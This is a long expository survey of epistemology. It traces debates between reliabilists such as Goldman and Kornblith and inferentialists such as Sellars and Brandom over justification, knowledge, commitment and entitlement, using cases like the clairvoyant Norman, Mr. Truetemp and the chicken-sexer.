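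Goldman also saw that reliability was not sufficient for justification. Suppose Jones's parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia at seven and that his apparent memories of that year are not real. He has excellent reason to trust them but goes on believing what he remembers. His memory is reliable, yet his beliefs do not seem justified. Goldman argued that Jones could and should have used his parents' testimony, and that he would then have given up the beliefs. He therefore added that a belief is justified only if the believer has no reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led her not to hold it if she had used that process as well.

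This added condition is hard to apply without the word "should", although the word does not appear in it. Goldman says that people need not use every available process and often need not gather new evidence. He has in mind processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what follows from it. A reliabilist can avoid the word "should" by listing these processes. Someone who accepts claim (b), that knowing requires an entitlement no description of causes captures, will suspect that the reliabilist chose them by asking what a believer is responsible for.

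Goldman made a second concession when he considered an imaginary world in which a kindly demon makes wishes come true. Wishful thinking is reliable there, so it seems it should justify beliefs. Goldman was unsure what to say. Among other replies, he suggested that people call a belief justified when they believe the process that produced it is reliable, whether or not it is. This may be a good account of how people use the word "justified", but it makes whether a belief counts as justified depend partly on what the people judging it believe.

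### Quine's psychology and Kim's objection

W. V. Quine seemed ready to give up asking about justification altogether. Empiricists before him had hoped to prove truths about nature from sensory evidence, or at least to translate talk about physical objects into talk about sensory experience. Proof was out of reach because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, argued that translation was out of reach too, because a single statement about physical objects usually has no sensory consequences of its own. For example, a driver who believes "The bridge is closed" will expect to see a lowered barrier only if she also makes assumptions about barriers, the light and the police. If she sees no barrier, any of these assumptions could be false.

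Quine asked why epistemologists should not "settle for psychology." He thought they should study how a human being, treated as a natural object, receives patterns of light and other stimulation and eventually produces a description of a three-dimensional world. He denied that using science for this is circular. It would be if the aim were to prove that science is sound, but he thought philosophers should give up that aim and try to understand how people get from evidence to theory.

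Quine also gives an account of observation, which has nothing like Sellars's recognition condition. He defines an observation sentence as one on which all speakers of the language give the same verdict when given the same stimulation. "The barrier is down" probably qualifies, because fluent speakers looking at the same barrier will agree about it without needing to know that their own reports are reliable.

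Kim (1988), in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?*, objected that this changes the subject. Since Descartes, epistemologists had tried to find criteria for which beliefs people ought to accept or reject, and to work out what people know by those criteria. Quine's psychologist doesn't have to do either. She can explain how the sight of a barrier leads the witness to believe that the bridge is closed, and equally well how a black cat leads Ingrid to believe that her neighbourhood is dangerous. Unless she adds a standard, she has not ranked one belief above the other. Kim concluded that without a normative concept of justification we lose the concept of knowledge as well.

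Quine may not have meant to drop norms. *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* points out that he pursued normative questions before and after the essay, and in 1986 he compared normative epistemology to engineering, as a technology for finding truth. The objection has less force against Goldman, because reliability is a standard, and the witness ranks above Ingrid by that standard.

Kim agreed with Goldman on one point, that epistemic appraisal supervenes on other facts. This means that two beliefs cannot differ in how justified they are unless they also differ in some non-epistemic way. If he is right, two people with the same training, history and surroundings cannot differ in what they are justified in believing. But Kim's point does not show which facts matter. A follower of Sellars could accept it and say that the relevant facts include how other speakers treat the believer.

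Kim's second objection, which does apply to Goldman, is that nobody can attribute beliefs to a person without a normative concept of rationality. Before a psychologist can treat the sounds someone makes as a description of the world, she has to assume that the speaker is broadly reasonable. If Kim is right, Goldman was wrong to take "believes" as a purely descriptive starting point. Kim's claim is weaker than claim (c), because an animal might behave reasonably without being able to give or ask for reasons.

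### Kornblith on animals and norms

In *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002), Hilary Kornblith thinks that epistemologists should study knowledge itself rather than the ordinary concepts that Goldman had tried to analyse, just as a chemist studies aluminium rather than what people mean by the word. He takes knowledge to be a natural kind, a category whose members have properties that go together for causal reasons. His evidence comes from research on animal behaviour. A piping plover, for example, pretends to have a broken wing to lead a predator away from its nest. To succeed, it has to keep track of where the predator is and whether it is following.

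An individual plover's beliefs and desires are enough to explain what it does, since it would do the same if its belief were false. But Kornblith argues that to explain why plovers have their cognitive abilities, biologists need to say that these abilities reliably produce true beliefs, and that such beliefs help the birds survive and breed. He therefore identifies knowledge with reliably produced true belief, in people as well as birds.

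Sellars could accept the biology but deny that people and plovers share a single kind of knowledge. Jade turned out to be two minerals that look alike, and "knowledge" might similarly cover both an ability that animals have and a standing that only speakers have. Kornblith has to show that the human practice of giving reasons is not important enough to make human knowledge a separate kind. One argument in his favour is that people who reason carefully about why they believe something often make up a flattering story, so reflection does not always make beliefs more reliable.

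Kornblith also answers the complaint that naturalists have no place for norms. He thinks that epistemic norms rest on what believers want, but that they apply to everyone, even though people want different things and some do not care about truth. Whatever a person wants, she has to work out which actions will get it for her, and she is likely to choose badly if her beliefs about their consequences are false. So anyone who wants anything has a reason to want reliable ways of forming beliefs. This is a good argument for caring about truth in general. It is less convincing about particular beliefs, because a patient who overestimates her chances may recover better, even though her belief goes against the evidence.

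### Norman and Truetemp

BonJour considered easier cases before turning to Norman, the clairvoyant of the opening section. In one, Samantha believes through clairvoyance that the President is in New York, although news reports and live television pictures seem to show him in Washington. Goldman's added condition excludes her belief, because she has evidence that would make her give it up if she used it properly. Norman has no such evidence, either about the President or about his own power. BonJour argued that Norman is still irrational, because from Norman's own point of view it is an accident that his belief is true. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, takes our verdict on clairvoyance to indicate that reliability is not sufficient for justification.

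One reply is to accept that Norman knows. Goldman left room for this in 1967, when he said that people might decide to count extrasensory perception as a source of knowledge if conclusive evidence showed that it worked. But the scientists who tested Norman would have that evidence, and they have not shared it with him.

In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman replied that Norman does have relevant evidence. If Norman were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed by now that some of his beliefs had no apparent source and turned out to be true. He hasn't, so he should conclude that he has no such power and give up his belief about the President. This reply works if Norman has had plenty of time to notice, but if that belief is the first his clairvoyance has given him, the lack of a track record is not evidence that he lacks the power.

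In a 1990 example from Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly puts a tiny device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the right figure. He accepts these thoughts without asking where they come from, and never checks them against a thermometer. He now thinks, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. Lehrer says Mr. Truetemp has correct information but does not know the temperature, because he has no idea that his thoughts about it are reliable.

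A reliabilist can object to how Truetemp got his ability. Goldman considered a similar case in 1976. Sam, who could not tell the twins apart, hits his head, and from then on he takes someone to be Judy only if she has a mole over her left eye. Judy happens to develop one that same day, so Sam can now tell the twins apart. Goldman doubted that Sam knows which is which, and added that the tendency to form the belief must have an "appropriate genesis". He admitted he could not say what makes a genesis appropriate. Surgery alone can't make one inappropriate, because people with cochlear implants know what others are saying to them.

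Implant users, unlike Truetemp, have found out that their device works. He could find out too by checking a few of his thoughts against a thermometer, and almost everyone would then agree that he knows the temperature. Lehrer would say the checks give him a reason he lacked. A reliabilist could say instead that they remove a ground for doubt, since sensible people distrust precise figures that come to mind from no apparent source. On that view, someone who never had the doubt, such as a child born with the device, might know the temperature without any checks. Lehrer would deny this, and the original story is compatible with both views.

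### What a thermometer lacks

In 1973, David Armstrong explained knowledge by comparing a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his account, non-inferential knowledge is a belief whose properties guarantee, by the laws of nature, that it is true.

No reliabilist has to say that the thermometer itself knows how warm the room is, because it obviously has no beliefs. It may also fail to discriminate between temperatures, since a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is always right in a room that stays at 20. Even a good thermometer cannot take account of evidence against its own reading. If someone holds a candle under it, the reading goes up, but a person who sees the candle will not believe that the room has become hotter. Goldman added this kind of correction to his theory because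 of Jones.

Sellars's recognition condition is stricter than Goldman's requirement that the believer have no available process that would lead her to give up the belief. Goldman considered also requiring the believer to have a reliably produced belief that her first belief is reliably caused, but he rejected this partly because it would exclude animals and young children. His theory therefore gives the more natural result for the four-year-old who sees that the traffic light is green. It gives no result for the parrot at the bridge until we settle whether the parrot believes anything, and Goldman does not explain the notion of belief on which that depends.

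## Brandom's account of knowledge as commitment and entitlement, 1983 to 1994

Sellars held that a knower must be able to justify what she says, but he left it unclear whom her justification has to satisfy. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Richard Rorty answered that it has to satisfy the people she talks to. Drawing on Sellars and Quine, he argued that justification is a matter of conversation and social practice, not a special relation between a belief and the thing it is about. On this view, a witness's report carries authority because of what her society lets her say, and that authority has no deeper foundation.

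A whole society can reason badly. If everyone in a town takes a black cat on the road as proof that the bridge is closed, Rorty seems bound to call them justified. He can say that they may still be wrong about the bridge, since people can be justified without being right, but it is hard to see how he could say that they are all wrong about what counts as a reason. Robert Brandom, Rorty's former doctoral student, agreed that justification is social but not that the community decides it collectively. In his paper *Asserting* (1983) and his book *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes individuals who keep track of one another, each from their own point of view.

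### Commitment and entitlement

Suppose Ana tells Ben that the bridge is closed. She gives him permission to repeat the claim and reason from it, and she takes on the job of defending it if someone doubts it. Brandom calls these the authority and the responsibility that come with an assertion. If Ben repeats the claim to a friend who questions it, he can say he heard it from Ana, and then it is up to her to defend it. In a later summary, Brandom (2018) describes making a claim as using one's "authority to make oneself responsible".

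His account uses four terms:

- **Commitment** is the standing of someone who has made or accepted a claim, and so answers for it and for what follows from it.
- **Entitlement** is the standing of someone who has a right to a commitment.
- **Attributing** a commitment or an entitlement to someone means treating her as having it.
- **Undertaking** a commitment means doing something that entitles other people to attribute it.

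Brandom explains undertaking a commitment in terms of attributing one. He illustrates this with an old practice of British army recruiters, in which disguised officers offered a shilling to drinkers in taverns. Accepting the coin counted as enlisting. A man who took it had undertaken to serve, whatever he thought he was doing, because taking it entitled the army to hold him to that commitment.

Commitment differs from belief as psychologists would describe it, because a person is committed to whatever follows from her claims, including things she has never thought of. If Ana claims that the bridge is closed, she is also committed to the claim that the number 12 bus can't cross it, even if she has never heard of that bus. Brandom distinguishes the commitments a person acknowledges, by asserting them or being ready to, from those she has only because they follow from her other commitments.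 He thinks people use the word "belief" for both.

### Three relations among claims

To know what Ana has taken on, Ben has to know how her claim is related to others. Brandom uses three relations:

- **Commitment-preserving inference.** Anyone committed to the premises is thereby committed to the conclusion. "The bridge is closed" leads in this way to "Cars can't cross it."
- **Entitlement-preserving inference.** Anyone entitled to the premises has some entitlement to the conclusion, though other information can take it away. "The road sign says that the bridge is closed" leads in this way to "The bridge is closed." Someone can accept what the sign says without being committed to the bridge's being closed, since signs are sometimes wrong.
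- **Incompatibility.** Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one removes entitlement to the other, as with "The bridge is closed" and "The bridge is open."

The first two roughly correspond to deductive and inductive reasoning, but Brandom doesn't require the inferences to be valid because of their logical form. The inference from "The bridge is closed" to "Cars can't cross it" is good because of what "closed" means when applied to bridges, and it doesn't need the extra premise that cars can't cross a closed bridge. Brandom follows Sellars in calling such inferences material. For an inferentialist, they help to fix what "closed" means, and someone who rejected all of them would not understand the word.

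If Ana had to justify every claim before she was entitled to it, she would first have to justify her justification, and could never begin. Brandom avoids this regress with a system of default and challenge. People treat one another as entitled to many claims until someone gives a reason for doubt. For example, nobody demands evidence that there have been black dogs. A challenge can also need justification, so a sceptic can't remove everyone's entitlement by repeating "How do you know?" Brandom suggests that the clearest way to challenge a claim is to assert something incompatible with it, because the challenger then has a claim of her own to defend. After a successful challenge, a speaker can regain her entitlement by giving a reason or by deferring to someone else who is entitled to the claim.

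### Keeping score at the bridge

MacFarlane (2009), in *Pragmatism and Inferentialism*, describes the simplest kind of score as a list of the claims a player is committed to, with a star beside each one she is entitled to. Suppose Ben keeps separate lists for Ana, Carla and himself. He hasn't been to the bridge and starts with no opinion about it. The table shows his lists after each of four remarks, leaving out further consequences such as the one about the bus.

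| What someone says | Ana | Carla | Ben | Does Ben think Ana knows the bridge is closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** Ana: "The bridge is closed." | "Closed": committed, entitled by default | No entries | No entries | No, because he has not accepted the claim himself |
| **2.** Carla: "No, it's open." | "Closed": committed, not entitled | "Open": committed, not entitled | No entries | No |
| **3.** Ana: "The road sign says it's closed." | "Closed": committed, entitled again. "The sign says so": committed, entitled by default | "Open": committed, not entitled | "Closed" and "The sign says so": committed, entitled | Yes |
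| **4.** Carla: "That sign is stuck. It has said that since Friday." | "Closed": committed, not entitled. "The sign says so": committed, entitled | "Open": committed, not entitled. "The sign is stuck": committed, entitled by default | "Closed": withdrawn. "The sign says so" and "The sign is stuck": committed, entitled | No |

After the second remark, neither woman is entitled to her claim about the bridge, because each claim challenges the other and Ben has no reason yet to prefer either. Ana then gives a reason and Carla does not, so Ana regains her entitlement and Ben takes her word for it. The news about the sign removes Ana's entitlement again without showing that she is wrong. The sign does read as she reported, and the bridge may be closed. Carla still isn't entitled to "The bridge is open", because a broken sign is no evidence that it is.

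Carla could keep a different score. She believes the bridge is open, so on her list Ana never knows that it is closed, even after citing the sign. Ana might doubt Carla's story about the sign and go on treating herself as entitled. Brandom's model has no official scorer to decide between them. He thinks the difference between what is correct and what people take to be correct shows up inside each person's scorekeeping. Ben uses his own view of what follows from Ana's claim to distinguish what really follows from what she thinks follows. Others can do the same to Ben, and he can later do it to his earlier self. On this account a whole town can be wrong about black cats, since anyone who keeps score on the townspeople can say they are wrong, but that scorekeeper's point of view is also open to challenge.

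### What it is to call Ana a knower

After the third remark, Ben takes Ana to know that the bridge is closed. For Brandom this consists of three things:

1. Ben attributes to Ana a commitment to the claim.
2. Ben attributes to her an entitlement to that commitment.
3. Ben endorses the claim, which means that he undertakes the same commitment himself.

The steps match the belief, justification and truth of the old definition. But the definition treats truth as a third fact about the knower, and Brandom replaces it with something the person judging her does. When Ben accepts that the bridge is closed, he is taking a position on the bridge, not crediting Ana with an extra feature. This explains why nobody can consistently say "Ana knows that the bridge is closed, but it isn't", since the speaker would be undertaking a commitment and taking it back in one sentence. It also explains why "I know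 that it's closed" seems to add so little to "It's closed." When Ana talks about herself, attributing the commitment and endorsing the claim amount to the same thing, so she adds only that she is entitled to the claim.

One objection is that Ben can endorse a false claim. If the bridge is open, Ana doesn't know that it is closed, however firmly Ben believes it. Brandom can agree, because he is describing what someone does in *taking* Ana to know, and anyone who thinks the bridge is open will say that Ben is mistaken. So his account never implies that a person knows something false. But it also doesn't provide the conditions Goldman was looking for, which a person meets or fails to meet regardless of who is judging. Brandom thinks a theory of knowledge should explain what people are doing when they call one another knowers. A critic can accept his explanation and still ask what makes such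 a judgment correct when it is.

Brandom's account also faces the Gettier problem, because it keeps the three parts of the old definition. The witness in the earlier example believes that the bridge is closed because she sees a film crew's barrier, and she is right because the police have closed the far end. If Ben knows the whole story, he attributes the commitment to her and endorses the claim, so whether he says that she knows depends on whether he thinks she is entitled to it. If entitlement only requires reasoning responsibly, she is entitled, and Ben has to say that she knows. But he could also judge her entitlement by what he knows himself. Since a prop is no evidence that a bridge is closed, he would then deny that she is entitled and conclude that she doesn't know, which is the verdict most people want.

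The scorekeeping model fits the stricter reading better, because scorekeepers use their own views about what supports what. But on this reading, a careful person can lack entitlement because of facts she had no way of discovering. Entitlement is then partly external to her, even though Brandom describes it in the language of reasons. (Brandom's later argument with the reliabilists is largely about who supplies the reasons in such cases.)

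### Why neither rules nor regularities explain the norms

The table assumes that Ben can keep score correctly or incorrectly. In the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*, Brandom asks where such standards come from and rejects two simple answers.

One view is that norms are rules that people could write down. Suppose the rule is that a bridge is "closed" when its barrier is down. If the barrier has stopped halfway, Ben still has to apply the word "down" correctly. A second rule could tell him how, but he would have to apply that correctly too. Brandom takes this regress from Wittgenstein and concludes that explicit rules only work for people who can already do some things correctly without consulting a rule. The argument resembles Sellars's argument that nobody could learn a first language by obeying rules, but it doesn't depend on how anyone learns, since an adult who knew every rule by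 heart would face the same problem.

The other answer, which Brandom calls regularism, is that norms are regularities, so acting correctly means continuing a pattern. Brandom objects that any series of actions fits more than one pattern. Suppose a child has called a bridge "closed" ten times, each time when a red barrier was down. The eleventh time, the barrier is down but painted white. If she says "closed", she continues the pattern of saying it when a barrier is down, and if she stays silent, she continues the pattern of saying it only when a red barrier is down. Her past behaviour fits both patterns, so it can't show which response would be a mistake.

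A regularist can appeal to what the child *would* say in all sorts of circumstances, but these include fog and tiredness, when she might well call an open bridge closed. If whatever she is disposed to say is correct, she can't make mistakes. The regularist might instead say that a use is incorrect if the community tends to punish it. Brandom replies that the punishments also fit more than one pattern, and that a community can punish the wrong person.

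Defenders of claim (b) needed an argument like this, which is meant to show both that the words differ in meaning and that causal facts do not settle what is correct. It works against anyone who identifies correctness with a pattern in behaviour and does not explain why that pattern is the right one. It is less convincing against a naturalist who has a way of choosing the pattern. Ruth Millikan had argued in 1984 that the relevant pattern is the one that explains why a habit survived. Adults kept encouraging the child to say "closed" because they learned about barriers and bridges from it, and the colour of the paint played no part. This approach also allows for the child to make mistakes, just as a heart can fail to pump. Brandom would have to show that such histories also leave the choice of pattern open, and an argument about patterns in behaviour doesn't do that.

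Brandom argues that norms are implicit in a practice, because people treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect before anyone states a rule. He imagines a community in which people may enter a hut only if they show a leaf from a particular tree. In one version, the others beat anyone who enters without a leaf, and an outsider could describe this punishment without using normative words. In another, the offender loses permission to attend the weekly festival, so describing the punishment requires another norm. Brandom thinks that the norms of a linguistic community are mostly connected in this way, and he doesn't expect to be able to derive them from behaviour described without norms.

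Readers who want to know what norms are may feel that Brandom declines to say. *Brandom on the sources of normativity* calls this chapter one of the most unsatisfactory in the book, and describes his general aim as showing that the concept of a social norm can serve as a primitive in a theory of meaning. A theory doesn't have to define its primitives in terms of something simpler, just as physicists don't define charge that way, but they have to be clear enough for the theory to use, and critics have doubted whether commitment and entitlement are.

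### Is commitment normative?

Brandom introduces commitment and entitlement as counterparts of obligation and permission. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that the two pairs can't be related in the same way. Whatever a person is obliged to do, she is permitted to do, but people are often committed to claims they aren't entitled to, as Ana is at the end of the table.

Being committed to something also doesn't always give a person a reason for it. In Laurier's example, someone who has said that he will kill his neighbour is committed to doing it, but it is doubtful that this gives him any reason to. Commitments to claims are similar. Ana can't defend "The bridge is closed" by pointing out that she has already said so.

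Laurier also finds nothing normative in the relation between a commitment and its consequences. If Ana is committed to the bridge's being closed, then she is committed to cars' not being able to cross. She can't have the first commitment without the second, so having only the first can't be irrational. But she could admit that the bridge is closed and refuse to admit that cars can't cross it, and that would be irrational. Laurier therefore suggests replacing commitments with acknowledgements, and saying that acknowledging one claim rationally requires acknowledging another, which is a norm people can break. But acknowledging a claim is an intentional act, something a person does with a certain content in mind, and Brandom wanted to use norms to explain how anything comes to have such content. If Laurier is right, Brandom has to assume part of what he set out to explain.

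MacFarlane reaches a similar doubt by asking what Ana is committed to *doing*. She can't be committed to asserting her claim and all its consequences, since there are infinitely many and most aren't worth mentioning. She might be committed to showing, if challenged, that she is entitled to her commitment. But that explanation is circular, because it mentions the commitment it is supposed to explain. *Commitment and Obligation in Speech Act Theory* proposes instead that asserting something obliges the speaker to ensure that it is true. Ana has no control over the bridge, so presumably the most she can ensure is that she doesn't call it closed when it isn't.

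MacFarlane thinks that Brandom's considered view treats commitments as entries in a score, like strikes in baseball, and not as obligations to do anything. A strike doesn't oblige the batter to do anything, but anyone who understands strikes knows what counts as one, how it changes the rest of the score, and that a batter with three has to leave the plate. MacFarlane imagines scorekeepers who write sentences in a red column and a yellow column instead of speaking of commitments and entitlements. They may penalise a player who has a sentence in the red column but not in the yellow one. They are playing Brandom's game, yet nobody would be tempted to say that a sentence in the red column is itself an obligation.

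This weakens Laurier's objection, because a status can have a place in a normative practice without being an obligation or a reason. But it also weakens Brandom's case for starting from commitment and entitlement, an approach that was attractive partly because it promised to explain meaning in terms of what people do. MacFarlane replies that philosophers who start from truth can also connect meaning with what people do, since asserting is something people do and truth is in some sense a standard for it. To do better, Brandom would have to define his two statuses in terms of actions that people are or aren't allowed to perform. He comes closest when he explains attributing a commitment as being ready to penalise the speaker if she isn't entitled to it. But this explanation relies on entitlement, and MacFarlane finds no independent account of it.

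The baseball reading may be enough for the theory of knowledge, because claim (b) is about entitlement and doesn't depend on whether commitment is normative by itself. But the red and yellow columns also give a naturalist a possible response. O'Shea's anthropologist could record which sentences are in which column and predict who will be penalised, without penalising anyone herself. Whether she would have missed something depends on whether a player can deserve an entry that nobody gives them, so Brandom has to return to his argument against regularism.

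Laurier and MacFarlane also read incompatibility differently. Suppose Ana has excellent evidence that the bridge is closed, but absent-mindedly tells a visitor to take the number 12 bus across it. Taken literally, Brandom's definition means she loses her entitlement to both claims, and MacFarlane's scorekeeper does remove both stars. Laurier thinks Brandom can't have meant this, because a careless remark shouldn't take away Ana's right to a claim for which she has excellent evidence. He proposes that *entitlement* to one claim excludes entitlement to the other. This handles Ana's case better, because she surely still knows that the bridge is closed, but it gives commitment an even smaller role.

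### Incoherent positions

The stuck sign is hard to explain with the three relations. Carla's news that the sign is stuck takes away Ana's entitlement by undermining the inference from "The sign says so" to "The bridge is closed," but it is compatible with both claims. Laurier describes a similar case, in which a match's dryness is a reason to think it will light if struck and extreme cold is a reason to think it won't. Someone entitled to both premises has a reason for the conclusion and a reason against it. Laurier therefore separates having some entitlement to a claim from being entitled to it all things considered, and complains that Brandom uses one word for both.

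In *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons* (2024), Ulf Hlobil and Brandom deal with such cases by starting from positions instead of single claims. A position consists of some claims that a person accepts and some that she rejects. It is incoherent if nobody could be entitled to that whole combination. They then define two relations between a set of claims and a further claim A:

- The set **implies** A if accepting everything in the set while rejecting A is incoherent.
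- The set is **incompatible** with A if accepting everything in the set and accepting A as well is incoherent.

Hlobil and Brandom don't assume, as most formal logics do, that an incoherent position stays incoherent whatever else a person accepts. It can be incoherent to accept that the sign says the bridge is closed while rejecting that it is closed, but coherent if one also accepts that the sign is stuck. What the sign says then implies that the bridge is closed, but no longer does once the claim that the sign is stuck is added, as the fourth row of the table requires.

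The definition is also consistent with a point of Gilbert Harman's that MacFarlane uses against the older version. Harman's point is that a person need not infer a claim just because it follows from another. If Ana accepts that the bridge is closed and then sees a bus drive across, she should give up her claim about the bridge instead of concluding that there was no bus. An incoherent position requires her to give something up, but the incoherence doesn't determine what.

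"Incoherent" seems a harsh word for someone who reads the sign and doubts that the bridge is closed, since she may just be cautious. Hlobil and Brandom can answer that doubting isn't rejecting. Someone who has seen the sign, has nothing to say against it, and still denies that the bridge is closed holds a position that is hard to defend. But how hard depends on how often such signs are wrong, and a definition that sorts positions into coherent and incoherent has no obvious way to account for that.

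Santiago Napoli goes further in *Brandom Without Entitlement* (2025) and argues for dropping entitlement from the theory. A theory without entitlement could perhaps still explain what sentences mean, if it treated the incoherence of a position as basic instead of explaining it by what people can be entitled to. Knowledge would be harder to explain. Suppose Ana flips a coin to decide what to say about the bridge, and happens to be right. Ben attributes the commitment to her and shares it, and nothing she accepts need be incoherent. Without entitlement, he can't distinguish her from someone who has gone and looked. Anyone who gives up entitlement needs another way to exclude lucky guesses. They could appeal to reliability, though Brandom is unlikely to favor that.

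### Reasons a person has but doesn't use

Ben's score records Ana's commitments and entitlements, but not why she believes what she does. MacFarlane points out that a speaker can defend a claim by citing something that supports it, whether or not she ever inferred the claim from it. If Ana had guessed that the bridge was closed and noticed the sign only when Carla objected, her entries in the table would be the same. MacFarlane concludes that inferring, in the sense of drawing a conclusion from premises, has no official place in Brandom's inferentialism.

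A speaker also doesn't have to see the connection herself. In MacFarlane's example, a scorekeeper knows that Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet. On Brandom's account, she should count anyone entitled to "Phosphorus is bright" as entitled to "Hesperus is bright", even someone who thinks they are two different planets. MacFarlane calls this bizarre, and people don't normally use words such as "justified" this way.

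This matters for knowledge because of people like Ingrid, who ignored the crime reports about her neighbourhood and believed it was dangerous because of a black cat. If Ben challenges her, she can cite the reports. He will then count her as entitled to her belief, and since he shares it, he will have to say that she knows the neighbourhood is dangerous. Most philosophers would deny that she knows it, because the reports are not why she believes it.

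Brandom could let Ben consider more than what Ingrid says when challenged. If the police withdrew the reports and she still believed the neighbourhood was dangerous, Ben would have grounds for thinking the reports had never been her reason, and he could refuse to mark her as entitled to the belief. But he would then be asking what causes her belief, as Goldman said a theory of justification must.

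## The dispute over reliability and reasons from 1995

Brandom gives the causes of a belief some role in deciding whether it is knowledge. In *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, a 1998 essay that was later a chapter of his book *Articulating Reasons* (2000), he agrees with reliabilists that a person can know something because her belief comes from a reliable process, even if she can give no reason for it. But he argues that this can happen only among people who give reasons for much of what they believe, and that facts about nature alone cannot settle who is reliable. John McDowell, his colleague at Pittsburgh, thinks Brandom should not have conceded even that much to the reliabilists. The two men were already arguing about this in 1995.

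### The pottery expert and the chicken-sexer

Brandom's main example is an expert on Central American pottery who has learned to tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones by looking at them. She can't name any feature that distinguishes the two, and she doesn't trust her impressions. Before publishing, she examines the fragments under a microscope and tests them chemically. But her colleagues have followed her work for years and have noticed that her first impressions are usually right. When the tests confirm her impression that a fragment is Toltec, Brandom finds it reasonable for her colleagues to say that she already knew it was.

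If she thought she was reliable, she could say, "This looks Toltec to me, and I'm usually right about that," and philosophers who think a knower must be able to give reasons could agree that she knew. But she doesn't think so, and only her colleagues have that reason. She therefore fails Sellars's recognition condition, which required a speaker to know that her own reports are reliable. In 1995 Brandom called this requirement excessive. He proposed that whoever credits a person with knowledge must be able to cite her reliability as a reason, but that the person herself need not be able to.

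The example fits Brandom's own theory badly in one respect. On his account, people acknowledge a commitment by asserting a claim or being ready to assert it. The expert isn't ready to tell anyone that the fragment is Toltec until she has tested it, so it is doubtful that she believes it yet, and she may only have a hunch.

In the story philosophers tell, a chicken-sexer sorts newly hatched chicks into males and females with great confidence. She thinks she goes by how the chicks look, but tests have shown that she goes by smell. (The argument doesn't depend on whether real chicken-sexers are like this.) Brandom compares such people to patients with blindsight, who say they see nothing in part of their field of view, yet guess better than chance what is there. He calls someone super blindsighted if she has firm, reliable beliefs rather than guesses, but doesn't believe that she is reliable.

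### Parrots, rusting iron and belief

A reliabilist may want to generalise from these cases and suggest that reliability is always what turns a true belief into knowledge, and that good reasons help only because people who insist on having them tend to form true beliefs. Brandom replies by comparing two imaginary communities. In one, people form beliefs only when they think they have reasons for them. These people are unusually cautious but easy enough to imagine. In the other, people form mostly true beliefs by reliable processes, but nobody can ever give a reason for anything. Brandom doubts that people like this would have beliefs at all.

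He points out that many things respond reliably without believing anything. Iron reliably rusts in damp air and not in dry air, but it doesn't believe that the air is damp. His parrot squawks at red things but believes nothing about them, because its squawks play no part in any reasoning. The same is true of the people without reasons. If one of them ever used a belief as a reason for another, she could cite it. None of them ever can, so nothing they say serves as a premise or a conclusion, and their remarks seem to differ from the parrot's squawks only in being more varied.

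Brandom had made this point in 1995 by distinguishing local from global irrelevance. Whether a person has reasons may not matter to whether she knows one particular thing, but it must matter across everything she believes. He called people who overlook this "gonzo" externalists, and he thought they were mistaken about belief, not justification.

Brandom's argument therefore supports claim (c) from the opening section, that only reasoners have beliefs, which is compatible with reliabilism about knowledge. *Inferentialism and knowledge* (Zalabardo 2017) argues that a similar combination is consistent. Goldman assumed that people have beliefs and asked which of them are justified, and Brandom's examples of iron and parrots don't show that he answered that question wrongly. They show at most that reliability can't fully replace reasons, because it doesn't distinguish a believer from a measuring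 instrument.

### How exceptional are these cases?

Brandom also concludes that knowledge without reasons is exceptional in principle, a "fringe" phenomenon. This doesn't follow. Not everyone in a town can live on money borrowed from the neighbours, because somebody has to lend it, but most people may still be in debt. Similarly, a person who can give reasons for some of her beliefs may hold many others without reasons.

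Freedman (2008), in *Traumatic Blocking and Brandom's Oversight*, argues that this situation is common. Her examples are survivors of sexual abuse. A woman refuses to be alone with her father because she is convinced that she wouldn't be safe, but she can't say why. On Freedman's account she is right, and her belief comes from abuse that she can't recall. According to some theories of trauma, the event overwhelms the victim so much that she never takes it in well enough to remember it, while according to others she forms a memory but can't consciously recall it, perhaps for years. Even a survivor who remembers may not regard herself as a reliable witness if the people around her deny that such things happen. Because sexual violence is widespread, Freedman concludes that super blindsight is too, though she accepts that nobody could be super blindsighted about all of their beliefs.

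Psychologists disagree about whether people block out traumatic events and later recover the memories, so it is hard to say how many survivors fit her description. Some of her other examples are weaker support for her argument. She cites statistics on violence against women to show that survivors' general beliefs, such as that strangers can't be trusted, are likely to be true, but an unreliable process can produce a true belief. If an assault would leave a woman distrusting everyone she met, dangerous or not, her distrust wouldn't be a reliable sign of danger. The belief about the father is a better example, because what he did makes the survivor afraid of him in particular.

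Freedman could have used ordinary memory to make her point about frequency. Goldman describes a man who remembers Lincoln's date of birth but not where he learned it, and most adults are in the same position with most of what they learned at school. Most of them could at least say that their memory is good, so whether knowledge without reasons is rare depends on how little is enough to count as having a reason.

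Zalabardo shows that Brandom needs having a reason to count for a lot. Suppose a person has a reason for a belief whenever she believes something else that she thinks supports it. Nearly all beliefs may come with reasons in this sense. But a reason gives her knowledge only if it is true and really supports her belief, and if she has some right to accept it and to think that it supports the belief. In one of his examples, a man sees his neighbour drinking from a glass and correctly believes that it contains water, because he thinks she never touches alcohol. In fact she drinks heavily, so his reason is false and doesn't give him knowledge. The chicken-sexer who says she can see which chicks are male also has a reason that doesn't give her knowledge, but she is reliable and so may know anyway. Brandom's imaginary communities suggest that believers usually have something to say for their beliefs,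 but not that what they say is usually what makes those beliefs knowledge.

### Animals and infants

Brandom's argument easily excludes parrots and iron, because their states play no part in reasoning. Kornblith's piping plover never says anything, but when it leads a predator away from its nest, it seems to combine what it has noticed about the predator with what it knows about the nest to decide where to go, which is at least something like using two premises. To exclude the plover's states too, Brandom has to add that reasoning means giving and asking for reasons in a language, and the comparison with iron doesn't support that.

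In a footnote to his 1995 paper, Brandom says that animals have beliefs*, states that resemble beliefs. When a belief* is correct and comes from a reliable process, the animal has knowledge*. Brandom is happy to leave knowledge* to the reliabilists, but he thinks it has no more in common with knowledge than the parrot has with a person who reports that something is red.

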